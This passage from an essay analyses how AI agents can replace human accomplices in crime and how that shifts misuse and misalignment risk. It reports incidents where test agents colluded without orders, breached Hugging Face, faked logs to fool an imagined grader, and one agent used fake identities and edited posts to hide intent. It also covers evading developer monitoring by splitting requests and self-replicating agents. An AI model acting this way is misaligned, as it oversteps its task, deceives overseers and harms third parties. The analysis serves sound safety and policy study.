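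BOSSAI's operator met much more resistance. Commercial models helped build his infrastructure, but according to Cybernews they resisted every prompt to find or exploit a weakness. Open models from Chinese companies refused too, and some of their replies included lectures on cyber law. He fell back on weaker models he ran himself, and their mistakes slowed him down.

It isn't clear why Claude and Codex mostly obeyed one attacker while commercial models refused another. The two men may have used different models, and they certainly wrote different prompts. Acronis hasn't published a count of refusals to compare with the ten from OALABS. The cases suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on who is asking and how, which makes any single refusal rate hard to interpret.

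A larger collection of logs supports the more pessimistic reading. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos gathered prompt histories that attackers had left on exposed machines. Their report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, found that safeguards gave little protection, whichever model the attackers used. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of the models were closed, so their developers could in principle monitor them.

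In one of the Talos cases, a man with little understanding of programming had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic from hijacked devices. The model objected as nearly 2,000 Android televisions began connecting to it, and kept objecting as he pressed for more, but by then he already had the basic tool. In another case, a model called a mass-mailing scheme close to phishing, then withdrew the objection even though the sender's own files supported it.

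When a model stops halfway through a job, the operator keeps the code it has written and can give the rest of the work to another model. Talos observed one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to one without, which completed the task. An accomplice who quits halfway, by contrast, takes their skills and knowledge with them, and the organiser may worry about what they will say.

However, all these logs come from people who carried on long enough to attract a researcher's attention. Someone who asked for help breaking into a company's network, was refused and gave up would have left no stolen data and no exposed server with victims' files. The logs therefore understate how many crimes refusals prevent, and nobody knows by how much.

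### Asking ten people and asking one model twenty times

Suppose a crime needs ten accomplices, and each person the organiser asks agrees with probability 0.8. The chance that the first ten all agree is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The organiser can replace people who refuse. If 80% of people agree, the organiser would have to ask an average of 12.5 people to recruit ten, so two or three would learn something about the plan without joining it. If each of those who refuse has a 10% chance of going to the police, there is about a 22% chance that at least one does. At the 42% rate of agreement in the die-roll task, the organiser would have to ask about 24 people, and about 14 of them would refuse.

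Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If an operator tries 20 times and the tries are independent, the model will comply at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The refusals leave no human witnesses. The model would thus be a weaker barrier than needing the agreement of all ten people in a group where each says yes 80% of the time.

The 88% depends on the tries being independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests every time and obeys the other 20% half the time. It still refuses 90% of the time, but after 20 tries the operator will have succeeded with only about 20% of requests. But an operator who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than with independent tries.

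A crime with several steps also requires the operator to succeed at each one. If it takes ten different harmful tasks, and the operator has an 88% chance of getting each one done within 20 tries, the chance of getting all ten done is about 27%. But once a model has written a working tool, the operator never needs to ask for it again, as in the case of the hijacked televisions.

The largest correction comes from the developer, who can see the refusals even though nobody else can. Let *s* be the chance that the model complies on any one try, and let *m* be the chance that the developer closes the account after a refusal. With *r* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*), the chance of succeeding within *n* tries on one account is

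*s*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

The table uses *s* = 10% and *n* = 20. Its last column assumes that the operator has five such accounts, with up to 20 tries on each, and that the developer doesn't link them.

| Chance that a refusal closes the account | Success with one account | Success with five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | over 99% |
| 10% | 52% | 97% |
| 30% | 27% | 79% |
| 50% | 18% | 63% |

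So even a modest chance of losing the account makes repeated attempts much less useful, unless the operator can easily get another, as many can. The propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. One group of extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked other organisations for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim, so anyone tracing the account would have found the victim first.

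Developers sometimes close accounts over refused requests. Forkast reports that in a campaign Unit 42 investigated, OpenAI's models refused requests that broke the company's rules, and its safety systems flagged and disabled the attacker's account before Unit 42 shared any intelligence. The attacker was also using DeepSeek, and OpenAI couldn't cut off that access.

Criminals seem to take monitoring seriously. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reproduces a forum post that recommends avoiding monitoring by running open-weight models on one's own machine. An operator who does this is in the first row of the table and can retry a request as often as the hardware allows, though a model with weak safeguards may comply the first time. Lawfare argues that the OALABS attacker could now have automated his work just as well with a locally run model.

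Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may also leave more evidence than delegating to humans. The OALABS logs, for example, preserved the attacker's exact words, whereas lawyers can challenge an accomplice's memory of a conversation in court.

### Agents that put the law above their operator

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders to commit crimes, as a human employee should. Such an agent would work loyally for its *principal*, the person it acts for, but only within the law.

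O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this design with *AI henchmen*, agents that are just as loyal but obey the law only when it suits the principal. A henchman would break the law only when discovery was unlikely and the gain outweighed the risk, because getting its principal sued or arrested would be bad service. This makes it close to the ideal accomplice for a criminal, and they expect there may be a market for such agents unless the law intervenes.

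Older proposals for law-abiding computers relied on programmers translating particular rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. They propose that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them any rights. They care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the law on harming others. They don't insist on obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk when it is unclear what the law requires.

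To enforce this, they suggest lawsuits and fines against people who develop or use henchmen. In the riskiest settings, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. They also mention technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

A ruler who gives an illegal order today depends on officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. Courts often can't punish the state afterwards because it and its officials have legal immunity. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive any government power. The proposal is mainly about governments. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when such requirements would be justified elsewhere, so citing them in support of rules for every coding assistant would overstate their position.

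Few people would dispute that an AI agent should refuse to help a private operator commit a crime. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. But they note that the law restrains human agents partly by threatening them with fines and prison, and it can't threaten software. Developers would have to train agents to obey the law.

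A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version that O'Keefe posted online in 2022, argued that a separate commitment to the law would add nothing, because an AI system designed to follow human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true if the preferences are those of humanity in general, but an agent that follows its operator's preferences would need some other reason to refuse if the operator wanted to rob a bank.

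Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers whether the law can give duties to something that isn't a person, and finds a similar legal form in Spain. Law-following AI has attracted serious academic attention, including a three-day workshop of more than forty scholars in August 2025, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) don't claim that they agreed.

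The OALABS case points to a more practical difficulty. Claude knew enough law to see that breaking into companies is illegal, but it also needed to know that these companies hadn't given permission. A penetration test and a criminal break-in can use the same commands, and only the owner's consent makes the test legal. An agent that always tries to follow the law but believes a false story about consent is somewhat like Saunders's wife, who handed over the apple without knowing it was poisoned.

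Law-following agents would therefore be most effective against operators who can't hide what they want. A minister who orders an agent to delete an opponent's voter registration would struggle to give an innocent explanation, while a hacker can easily claim to be testing a network's security. Requiring proof of the network owner's consent would make that claim harder to fake, but it would also slow down thousands of legitimate testers.

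### Whether an agent should inform on its operator

A refusal stops one agent from doing one job, and the operator can look for another agent. A report to the police could stop the operator altogether. In the published cases, though, no agent reported anyone. The attackers were discovered because a developer or a victim noticed them, or because they had left a server exposed.

The main argument for letting agents report crimes is that it would restore the risk of betrayal, which Katyal values in the fight against gangs and which an operator avoids by having no human accomplices. An agent that has planned an extortion campaign has details of the targets, methods and demands, so it could reveal far more of the crime than most human accomplices could. Even the possibility of a report would force the operator to tell each agent as little as possible, which would slow the work, as secrecy slows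 a gang. Making a service report its customers would not be entirely new, since banks in many countries already have to report suspicious payments.

False alarms are the strongest argument against having agents report users to the police. Suppose that 100,000 people use an agent for security work and that 100 of them are criminals. If the agent reports 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else, the police will receive 90 correct reports and 999 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the reports will be right. The assumed error rates seem too low, because Claude and Codex did poorly at telling a criminal from a professional in the OALABS sessions.

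Outsiders could also deliberately cause false reports. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, people with no authority over an agent persuaded it to hand over its owner's emails. If an agent could contact the police by itself, a rival might plant documents for the agent to find, leading it to accuse its innocent owner.

Reporting users to the police would also make law-abiding people trust AI agents less. Riedl and Desai explain that the law expects a human agent to act for the principal's benefit, so that the principal doesn't have to spell out every wish. People tell an assistant about their debts, illnesses and quarrels on that understanding. If any of this might reach the police because a model misread a joke, they would tell it less or switch to a model that doesn't report.

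The operators who matter most could probably prevent an agent from reporting them. An operator who controls the scaffold can leave out any means of contacting the authorities. With an open-weight model, the operator can also remove the tendency to report. Reporting would then mostly catch people who use a commercial service, whom the developer can already monitor.

For those people, it makes more sense for the developer to decide. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the operations in its 2026 report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A company can compare many accounts for signs of the same operator, have a person examine the logs before it accuses anyone, and answer for its mistakes in court. But a company is slower than an agent that could raise the alarm during the crime, and customers have to trust its staff not to read more than they need to. An agent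 could still help by passing its suspicions to the company's reviewers instead of the police.

Riedl and Desai also discuss a milder duty than informing, which is to disclose whom the agent is working for. The law encourages human agents to do this when they do business for somebody else, so that the other side knows whom it is dealing with and who is liable if something goes wrong. Riedl and Desai want AI agents in online commerce to do the same. If agents also did this when hiring people for errands, a gig worker would know who wanted a parcel collected and could tell the police later. The operator could give a false name, so the site or the model's developer would have to check it.

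## What the change does to the balance between misuse and misalignment

The abilities that make AI agents useful to criminals also increase the risk from misalignment, though not necessarily by the same amount or at the same time. Agents that can do the work of accomplices may be able to do some of it without an operator. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. A rule that agents must disclose whom they work for assumes that somebody gave them their orders, so it may not address cases like this.

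### The two risks as products

The harm to expect from misuse in a year is roughly

*W* × *A* × *S* × *H*,

where *W* is the number of people who want to commit a crime, *A* is the share of them with access to capable agents, *S* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm each success does. For misalignment, it is

*D* × *M* × *U* × *K*,

where *D* is the number of tasks people give to agents, *M* is the chance that the agents on a task pursue a harmful end, *U* is the chance that they achieve it without human help, and *K* is the harm when they do.

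The need for accomplices lowers *S*, because the operator has to find a team before starting the crime. The next table is an invented example in which each person asked agrees with probability 0.8, as before, and the other factors stay fixed.

| | Ten accomplices needed | Two needed | None needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to commit the crime | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with capable agents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
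| Chance of finding the accomplices | 11% | 64% | 100% |
| Chance that the crime then succeeds | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful crimes a year | 5 | 32 | 50 |

Most of the increase comes while the operator still needs some accomplices. An operator who needs two people, perhaps to move the money, succeeds about six times as often as one who needs ten.

Now suppose that people give agents a million tasks a year, and that in one task in 100,000 the agents pursue a harmful end. While they still need people's help, they succeed 0.1% of the time, or once in a hundred years. When they no longer need it, they succeed 5% of the time, or once every two years. (I.e. *U* stays below the criminal's 10%, because an operator supplies money, accounts and a name that agents acting alone would have to find.)

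In this example, misalignment incidents become fifty times as frequent and crimes about nine times as frequent, but there are still a hundred crimes for every misalignment incident. The two risks would be equal only if each incident did a hundred times as much harm as each crime. These numbers are made up, and others would give a different ratio. People who worry about misuse and people who worry about misalignment disagree largely about *M* and *K*, which nobody has measured.

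Other factors change as well. *H* rises because one operator can attack more victims. *D* should rise too, since an agent that can replace a criminal's accomplices can probably replace an office worker's colleagues. But *M* depends on how developers train their models, so removing accomplices does not directly affect it.

This is the main reason to expect misuse to increase first. If *M* were zero, misalignment would do no harm, while misuse would grow just the same. The published cases fit this order. The extortionist GTG-2002 was using Claude against 17 organisations in the summer of 2025, about a year before the Hugging Face breach. The real gap may be shorter, because developers and testers have only recently begun searching old records for agents that misbehaved.

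### A breach that nobody ordered

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

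OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder with a request for help as its name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

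The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a grading program would check their logs and reject any string obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using.

They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the imagined check worked. One agent discovered working login details on the open internet on 10 July, and early the next morning it got data out of one of the company's servers. By that afternoon another agent was running its own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during this period joined in. Many stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside had shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest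 a day later.

The agents organised themselves much like a gang. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and several agreed. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding, a problem that Conti needed managers to control.

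The agents' cooperation was far from perfect. They duplicated work, ignored one another's requests to wait and once mistook one another's identities. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person. Many more noted that the attack was outside their task, then joined it.

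None of the agents alerted a human to the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered doing so, and some of those decided it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. If the agents had been independent, the lack of any reports would mean that each had less than about a 0.23% chance of reporting the attack. But about 95% of them ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so the evidence is closer to a single observation than to 1,300.

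The incident is good evidence that agents can form a large working group without anyone organising it, but weaker evidence that they would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, had set a hacking task and, according to one of its researchers, had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

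### Unsanctioned actions in the Institute's tests

Two weeks later, on 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that an agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

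The agent had researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The Institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

It then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Some models took more of these actions than others.

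| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the total overstates how often such efforts begin. The setting was also unusual because agents had open internet access and the developers' hacking filters were switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond it, but agents sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI also can't say whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

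*M* probably varies enormously from one kind of task to another, with hard or impossible hacking tasks near the top of the range. If 21% were a fair estimate of *M* across all tasks, nobody could sensibly deploy the model. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

In their methods, these two incidents look a lot like the campaigns that people ordered.

| | Cairn campaign | Hugging Face breach | AISI's tests |
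|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the attack | Probably one person | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the agents were working towards | Access to companies' sites | A pass mark in a test | Solving a test |
| How they shared discoveries | A board built into the software | A board they improvised | Messages and accounts left on a public site |

The last row matters for the second step of the claim about replacing teams. OpenAI's agents produced something like Cairn's board within hours, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. If capable agents can work out coordination for themselves, a criminal may soon need less skill at building scaffolds than BOSSAI's operator did.

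### Coups as the largest case of replaced accomplices

The most developed argument about misuse on a national scale is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do all this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

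Davidson gave examples in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In Ghana, soldiers who had seized power eventually gave it back because many parts of society were unhappy with their rule. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted to rule illegally would get little help from them. Robots would have whatever loyalty their makers and owners gave them.

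A plotter wouldn't have to replace the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in his book *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing the radio station. Davidson thinks 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

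Forethought identifies three dangers. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone might build in a secret loyalty that tests don't detect, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for their own use. All three require AI far more capable than today's, so the cases of 2025 and 2026 can't confirm them. The description of another interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, mentions an estimated 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years.

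### Which risk deserves more attention

Davidson comes closest to holding that misuse now deserves more weight. He told AXRP that coups are second in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. But fewer people work on preventing coups, so he thinks an additional person would do more good there. One of his reasons is that many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI, whereas hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. He also expects a successful coup could last for a very long time.

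His ranking gives less support to worrying about lone criminals. He ranks AI-enabled hacking and terrorists with AI-designed diseases below coups, though he said he hadn't thought about the terrorism comparison in depth. Amodei fears a loner with a virologist's ability, but he too thinks the use of AI to seize power, mainly by large and established actors, is probably the greater worry. The best argument for worrying about lone fraudsters and hackers is that they already have victims.

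People who prioritize misalignment argue that it could cause greater harm. A fraudster wants to get rich, so he has no reason to destroy the economy that gives money its value. A misaligned system might have no such reason for restraint. One of the three Hugging Face investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last one.

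Misalignment can also occur in many places at once. In the example above, agents pursued a harmful end in one task in 100,000, or ten times a year. Suppose instead that nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and that in the remaining year a flaw in a popular model affects one task in 1,000. The average is the same, but now a thousand groups of agents go wrong at the same time and may find each other, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. Criminals' attempts aren't bunched together like this. On the other hand, a developer who discovers the flaw can withdraw the model, while there is no comparable way to stop a thousand criminals at once.

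One commenter on an online post about Forethought's report, *AI-enabled coups*, takes the argument from scale further, supposing that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A human takeover might then even be good news if it ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover. For example, a human takeover might destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were 20%, a coup that prevented it would lose 10% of that value but save 20% on average.

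One answer is that coups would mostly happen in worlds where this trade is a bad one. An AI system that seizes a country and then hands it to the person who gave the order is evidently fairly well aligned. If the chance of an AI takeover in such worlds was only 5%, a coup would lose 10% to save 5%. Someone attempting a coup would also have to trust AI systems that most people around them would want to restrain, and might train those systems to hide their loyalties from inspectors. Both the trust and the training would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

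Another reply is that a coup might not reduce the remaining risk by much. Other countries would still be racing, and a misaligned system might keep using the new ruler as long as a human front was useful. I find these replies stronger than the original argument, which works only if a coup doesn't make an AI takeover more likely.

The third position is that the two risks have a common cause and mostly the same remedies. In both kinds of takeover, AI becomes able to seize power without people's cooperation, either for itself or for a small group. Forethought argues that a coup is a danger whether or not researchers learn to align AI. If they do, a leader can align it to himself, and if they fail without realising it, he may stage a coup with systems that later turn on him.

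The replies to the post list measures that would reduce both dangers:

- inspecting models for hidden goals or loyalties
- protecting models from tampering, including by insiders
- monitoring and restricting what AI systems do
- setting clear rules for AI in government and the military
- publishing what models can do and what large amounts of computing power are for

They also mention putting all advanced AI development into a single national project. This might make misalignment less likely, because nobody would be racing, but it would probably give whoever ran the project a better chance of staging a coup.

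The overlap is smaller for ordinary crime. Inspecting a company's models for secret loyalties does not stop a fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home. Protecting the targets, however, also helps against ordinary crime. AISI's agent failed because a maintainer read the code before accepting it, and he would have stopped a human criminal the same way. So the third position seems right about the cause and about the remedies for coups, but it covers only part of what lone operators do.

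### Obedience cuts both ways

Developers usually consider an agent successful when it does exactly what its user wants, but that also makes it well suited to helping a criminal.

Misaligned agents give some protection against misuse. Davidson points out that a president who knew his AI systems were misaligned would be unwise to put them in charge of a robot army. If researchers solved alignment and everybody knew it, he would have one less reason to hold back. But a president who wrongly trusted his AI systems would not be deterred, and the country might end up with a coup followed by an AI takeover.

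Lone criminals have less to lose and seem willing to use agents that make mistakes. But an agent that exceeds its instructions can be worse for them than one that does too little. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", presumably after genies that grant wishes in ways nobody intended. AISI's agent set off the alarm by using Tor without being asked. If a thief's agents exceeded their instructions in 8% of runs, the average across AISI's test, a campaign of 1,200 attacks would contain about 100 such runs. Any of them might draw unwanted attention.

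Making agents more obedient would reduce misalignment but also make them better tools for misuse. Law-following AI is one attempt to avoid this trade-off, because the agent obeys its operator only within the law. A commenter on the coups post wants to go further and give AI systems their own sense of what a good purpose is, so that they resist being used for a bad one. Another commenter objects that if those values turned out to be terrible, it might be impossible to correct them, and would accept only AI that people can still adjust. But the wrong person could also adjust such an AI, so this disagreement has no easy solution.

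### Attacks with nobody behind them

Investigators already struggle to tell whether one person or ten directed a group of agents, and now they also have to consider that nobody may have. From inside Hugging Face's network, an attack by agents trying to pass a test would have looked much like one by agents working for a thief, and the message board that explained the attack was inside OpenAI.

Agents can also falsify the evidence. OpenAI's agents developed a way to make their logs show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The fakes they spotted were small, obvious experiments meant to deceive a grading program the agents imagined, rather than to hide from people. A subtle fake would be harder to notice. The possibility of faked logs weakens one advantage logs have over an accomplice's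 testimony.

Agents even had trouble identifying each other. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. An investigator reading such a board can't assume that the same agent always posts under a given name. AISI's agent also showed that what looks like a handful of people can be one piece of software.

The operator's instructions are probably still the best evidence of whether a harm came from misuse or misalignment. In ExploitGym, the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, whereas a Cairn user types in a target. Without the instructions as evidence, a criminal could claim that the agent acted on its own, and an honest operator whose agent really did so would struggle to prove it.

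According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether the behaviour came from a particular part of their training. Most of that information is available only to the developer. If the agents ran on an open-weight model on a rented server, there may be no one who could tell investigators even which models took part.

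### Agents that outlast their operators

A person can also start an agent that later keeps running without anyone's involvement. Some writers on AI safety worry about a version that copies itself, which they call a *personality self-replicator*. The instructions, notes and character that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another fit into text files of around 50 kilobytes, while the parameters of a large language model can take up a terabyte, some 20 million times as much. The agent can copy its files to another server, install OpenClaw there and connect to a model over the internet, without having to copy the model.

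Suppose a woman asks her agent to copy itself onto a rented server, which current agents can probably do. If she forgets about the copy, it may keep running as long as somebody pays for the server and the model. The copy could use a free hosting service or a saved credit card, or earn money through small jobs or scams. The copies that are best at staying online and copying themselves will become the most common, whatever the woman wanted.

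Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on how fast people shut the copies down. If each copy has a 20% chance of making another in a given week and a 10% chance of being shut down, the expected number grows by 10% a week, and one copy becomes about 140 in a year. If the chance of being shut down is 25%, the expected number shrinks by 5% a week, and the copies will probably die out. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services can all raise the chance of shutdown, though less easily if the agent uses an open-weight model and cryptocurrency.

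There is no confirmed case of agents spreading this way, and even people who worry about it compare the likely damage to that of computer viruses. But parts of the process have occurred. When the agent that started OpenAI's message board was running out of budget, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which took over as coordinator and kept pursuing the goal after the first agent stopped.

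A crime committed with AI agents could begin as misuse and become misalignment. If police arrest a fraudster, his agents might keep writing to victims from servers nobody has found. At first this is still misuse, because the agents are doing what he wanted. It becomes misalignment if he tells them to stop and they don't, or if their instructions change as they copy themselves. When police catch a gang's leader, the other members can often lead them to the rest of the operation. In this case, only the fraudster knew about the agents, and he may no longer know where they are.

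## Which existing safeguards still work against a single operator

The safeguards that police, banks, websites and AI developers use against large crimes each rely on something the criminal needs. An operator who replaces accomplices with AI agents has fewer people who might inform on them, and can sometimes avoid an AI developer's controls by using stolen access or an open-weight model. But a patched server is just as hard to break into however many people are involved.

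| Safeguard | What it relies on | What one operator with agents changes |
|---|---|---|
| Informants and plea bargains | A participant who talks | Few or no participants are left to talk |
| Conspiracy charges | An agreement between people | An agreement with an agent doesn't count |
| Searches for coordinated accounts | Signs of shared control | Most signs remain, but agents can hide some |
| Monitoring and bans by AI developers | The developer running the model | The operator can use a model that runs elsewhere |
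| Identity checks and access limits | The name on the account | The operator can buy someone else's access |
| Patching | Closing the flaw before an attack | There is less time to do it |
| Payment delays, bank checks and cash-out limits | Control over the movement of money | Little, because an agent can't be an account holder |

### Informants, conspiracy charges and fake accounts

If an operator relies on someone else to move the money or make the threatening calls, prosecutors can still offer that person a plea bargain in exchange for information, which Katyal counts as a benefit of prosecuting groups. But informants may not be essential even against a gang of seven, since police traced the alleged leader of the South Korean extortion gang through server logs.

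Conspiracy charges allow prosecutors to act before a crime happens. Krook explains that English law requires at least two people to agree on a course of action that will involve a crime, though they may have had little or no contact. In *Jackson* (1985), the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. The agreement itself made them guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice.

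An AI agent isn't a person in law, so planning a crime with one isn't conspiracy. Prosecutors can charge a lone operator with an attempt, but in England that requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. Some preparation is itself a crime, such as possessing a tool for use in fraud. The lack of a conspiracy charge therefore matters most when police want to step in early and the operator has done little except plan.

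Platforms' searches for coordinated accounts should hold up better. Social media companies look for groups of accounts that secretly have the same controller, using signs such as a shared device or internet address, identical posts, or activity at the same hours. These signs don't depend on how many people run the accounts. One person who runs 1,000 accounts from a single scaffold may even leave more of these signs than 80 employees with their own habits.

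Searches for coordination should work much better against a national campaign than against someone targeting a small town, who needs fewer accounts. Suppose a platform has a 0.5% chance of recognising any one fake account, and recognising one leads it to all the others through a shared server. It will discover a network of 1,000 accounts with probability 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%, but the probability for a network of ten is only about 5%. Ten personas were enough to create a false majority in the earlier example of a local group with 40 active members.

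Some operators are working to remove the signs that their accounts are fake. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a contractor that was building a platform to run more than 100,000 accounts on farms of cloud-based phones. AI would imitate ordinary scrolling on each new account for a while before the account posted any campaign messages. Another platform told its models to use local slang and "intentional typos", and to add grain to images so that they looked like phone photos.

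The contractor's platform was unfinished, so it isn't evidence that social media companies would miss the accounts. Such accounts also have to push the same messages eventually, or nobody would pay for them, and that repetition is a clue. Invisible watermarks are another clue. Google found its SynthID watermark in the profile photos of fake recruiters, which confirmed that AI had made them, but an operator can avoid this by using an image model that doesn't add watermarks.

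### An accomplice that sends its records to someone else

When an agent runs on a commercial model, the operator's instructions and the model's replies pass through the developer's computers. The developer may never read them, but it can, and a court can order it to hand over any records it has kept.

Anthropic publishes reports on governments' requests for its users' data. Krook cites *New York Times v Microsoft* as a precedent for court orders to preserve chat logs, which would stop a suspect from deleting the evidence.

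Prosecutors can get these logs without offering anyone a shorter sentence. But something has to draw attention to a log among millions of others, whereas an accomplice can go to the police unprompted. The log may also contain only a cover story.

An operator may also use a mixture of commercial and local models, like the one Markovic describes in exploit_agent. Each commercial developer then holds only part of the record, and no developer has the part from the local models.

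### Monitoring, bans and restricted access

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads on misuse from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Its investigators then read the activity, try to work out who is responsible and ban the accounts. Google also disables malicious Gemini accounts, uses classifiers to catch misuse and builds protections into the model.

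Checking requests one at a time is not enough, because attackers such as GTG-1002 divide their work into jobs that each look legitimate. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is therefore developing ways to recognise patterns across requests, such as an agent that carries out many steps unattended, chooses which machine to attack next and has hacking tools connected to it.

Linking sessions and accounts helps because weak evidence from single requests can add up. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a criminal, and criminals are 1.5 times as likely as honest testers to make any given request in a series. Twenty such requests from one account multiply the odds that its user is a criminal by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 77%.

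If the criminal spreads the 20 requests evenly over five accounts, the odds that each account belongs to a criminal grow only about fivefold, to a probability of 0.5%. A developer would then have to ban around 200 accounts to catch one criminal. But a developer who can connect the five accounts, for instance through a shared payment card or the same stolen files, can recover most of the evidence lost by the split. Real requests aren't independent, so 20 of them would provide less evidence than this calculation implies.

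A ban alone often does little to hinder the operator. As Help Net Security points out in its account of Krook's paper, someone can restart an agent under a new account faster than anyone can take enforcement action.

Blocking a request before the model answers it can do more than acting afterward, because the operator gets no code to use elsewhere. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. People who defend networks can still use the models for work that is also useful to attackers, through a Cyber Verification Program.

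Some evidence suggests that these restrictions help. In the hacking cases that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its more capable and more heavily protected models. However, attackers may have had less time with those models or less need for them, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it notices.

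An identity check establishes who opened an account but not who is using it. It still forces an operator who wants access to hacking tools to use their own name or obtain someone else's, much as criminals use bank accounts in money mules' names. This partly restores the need for another person.

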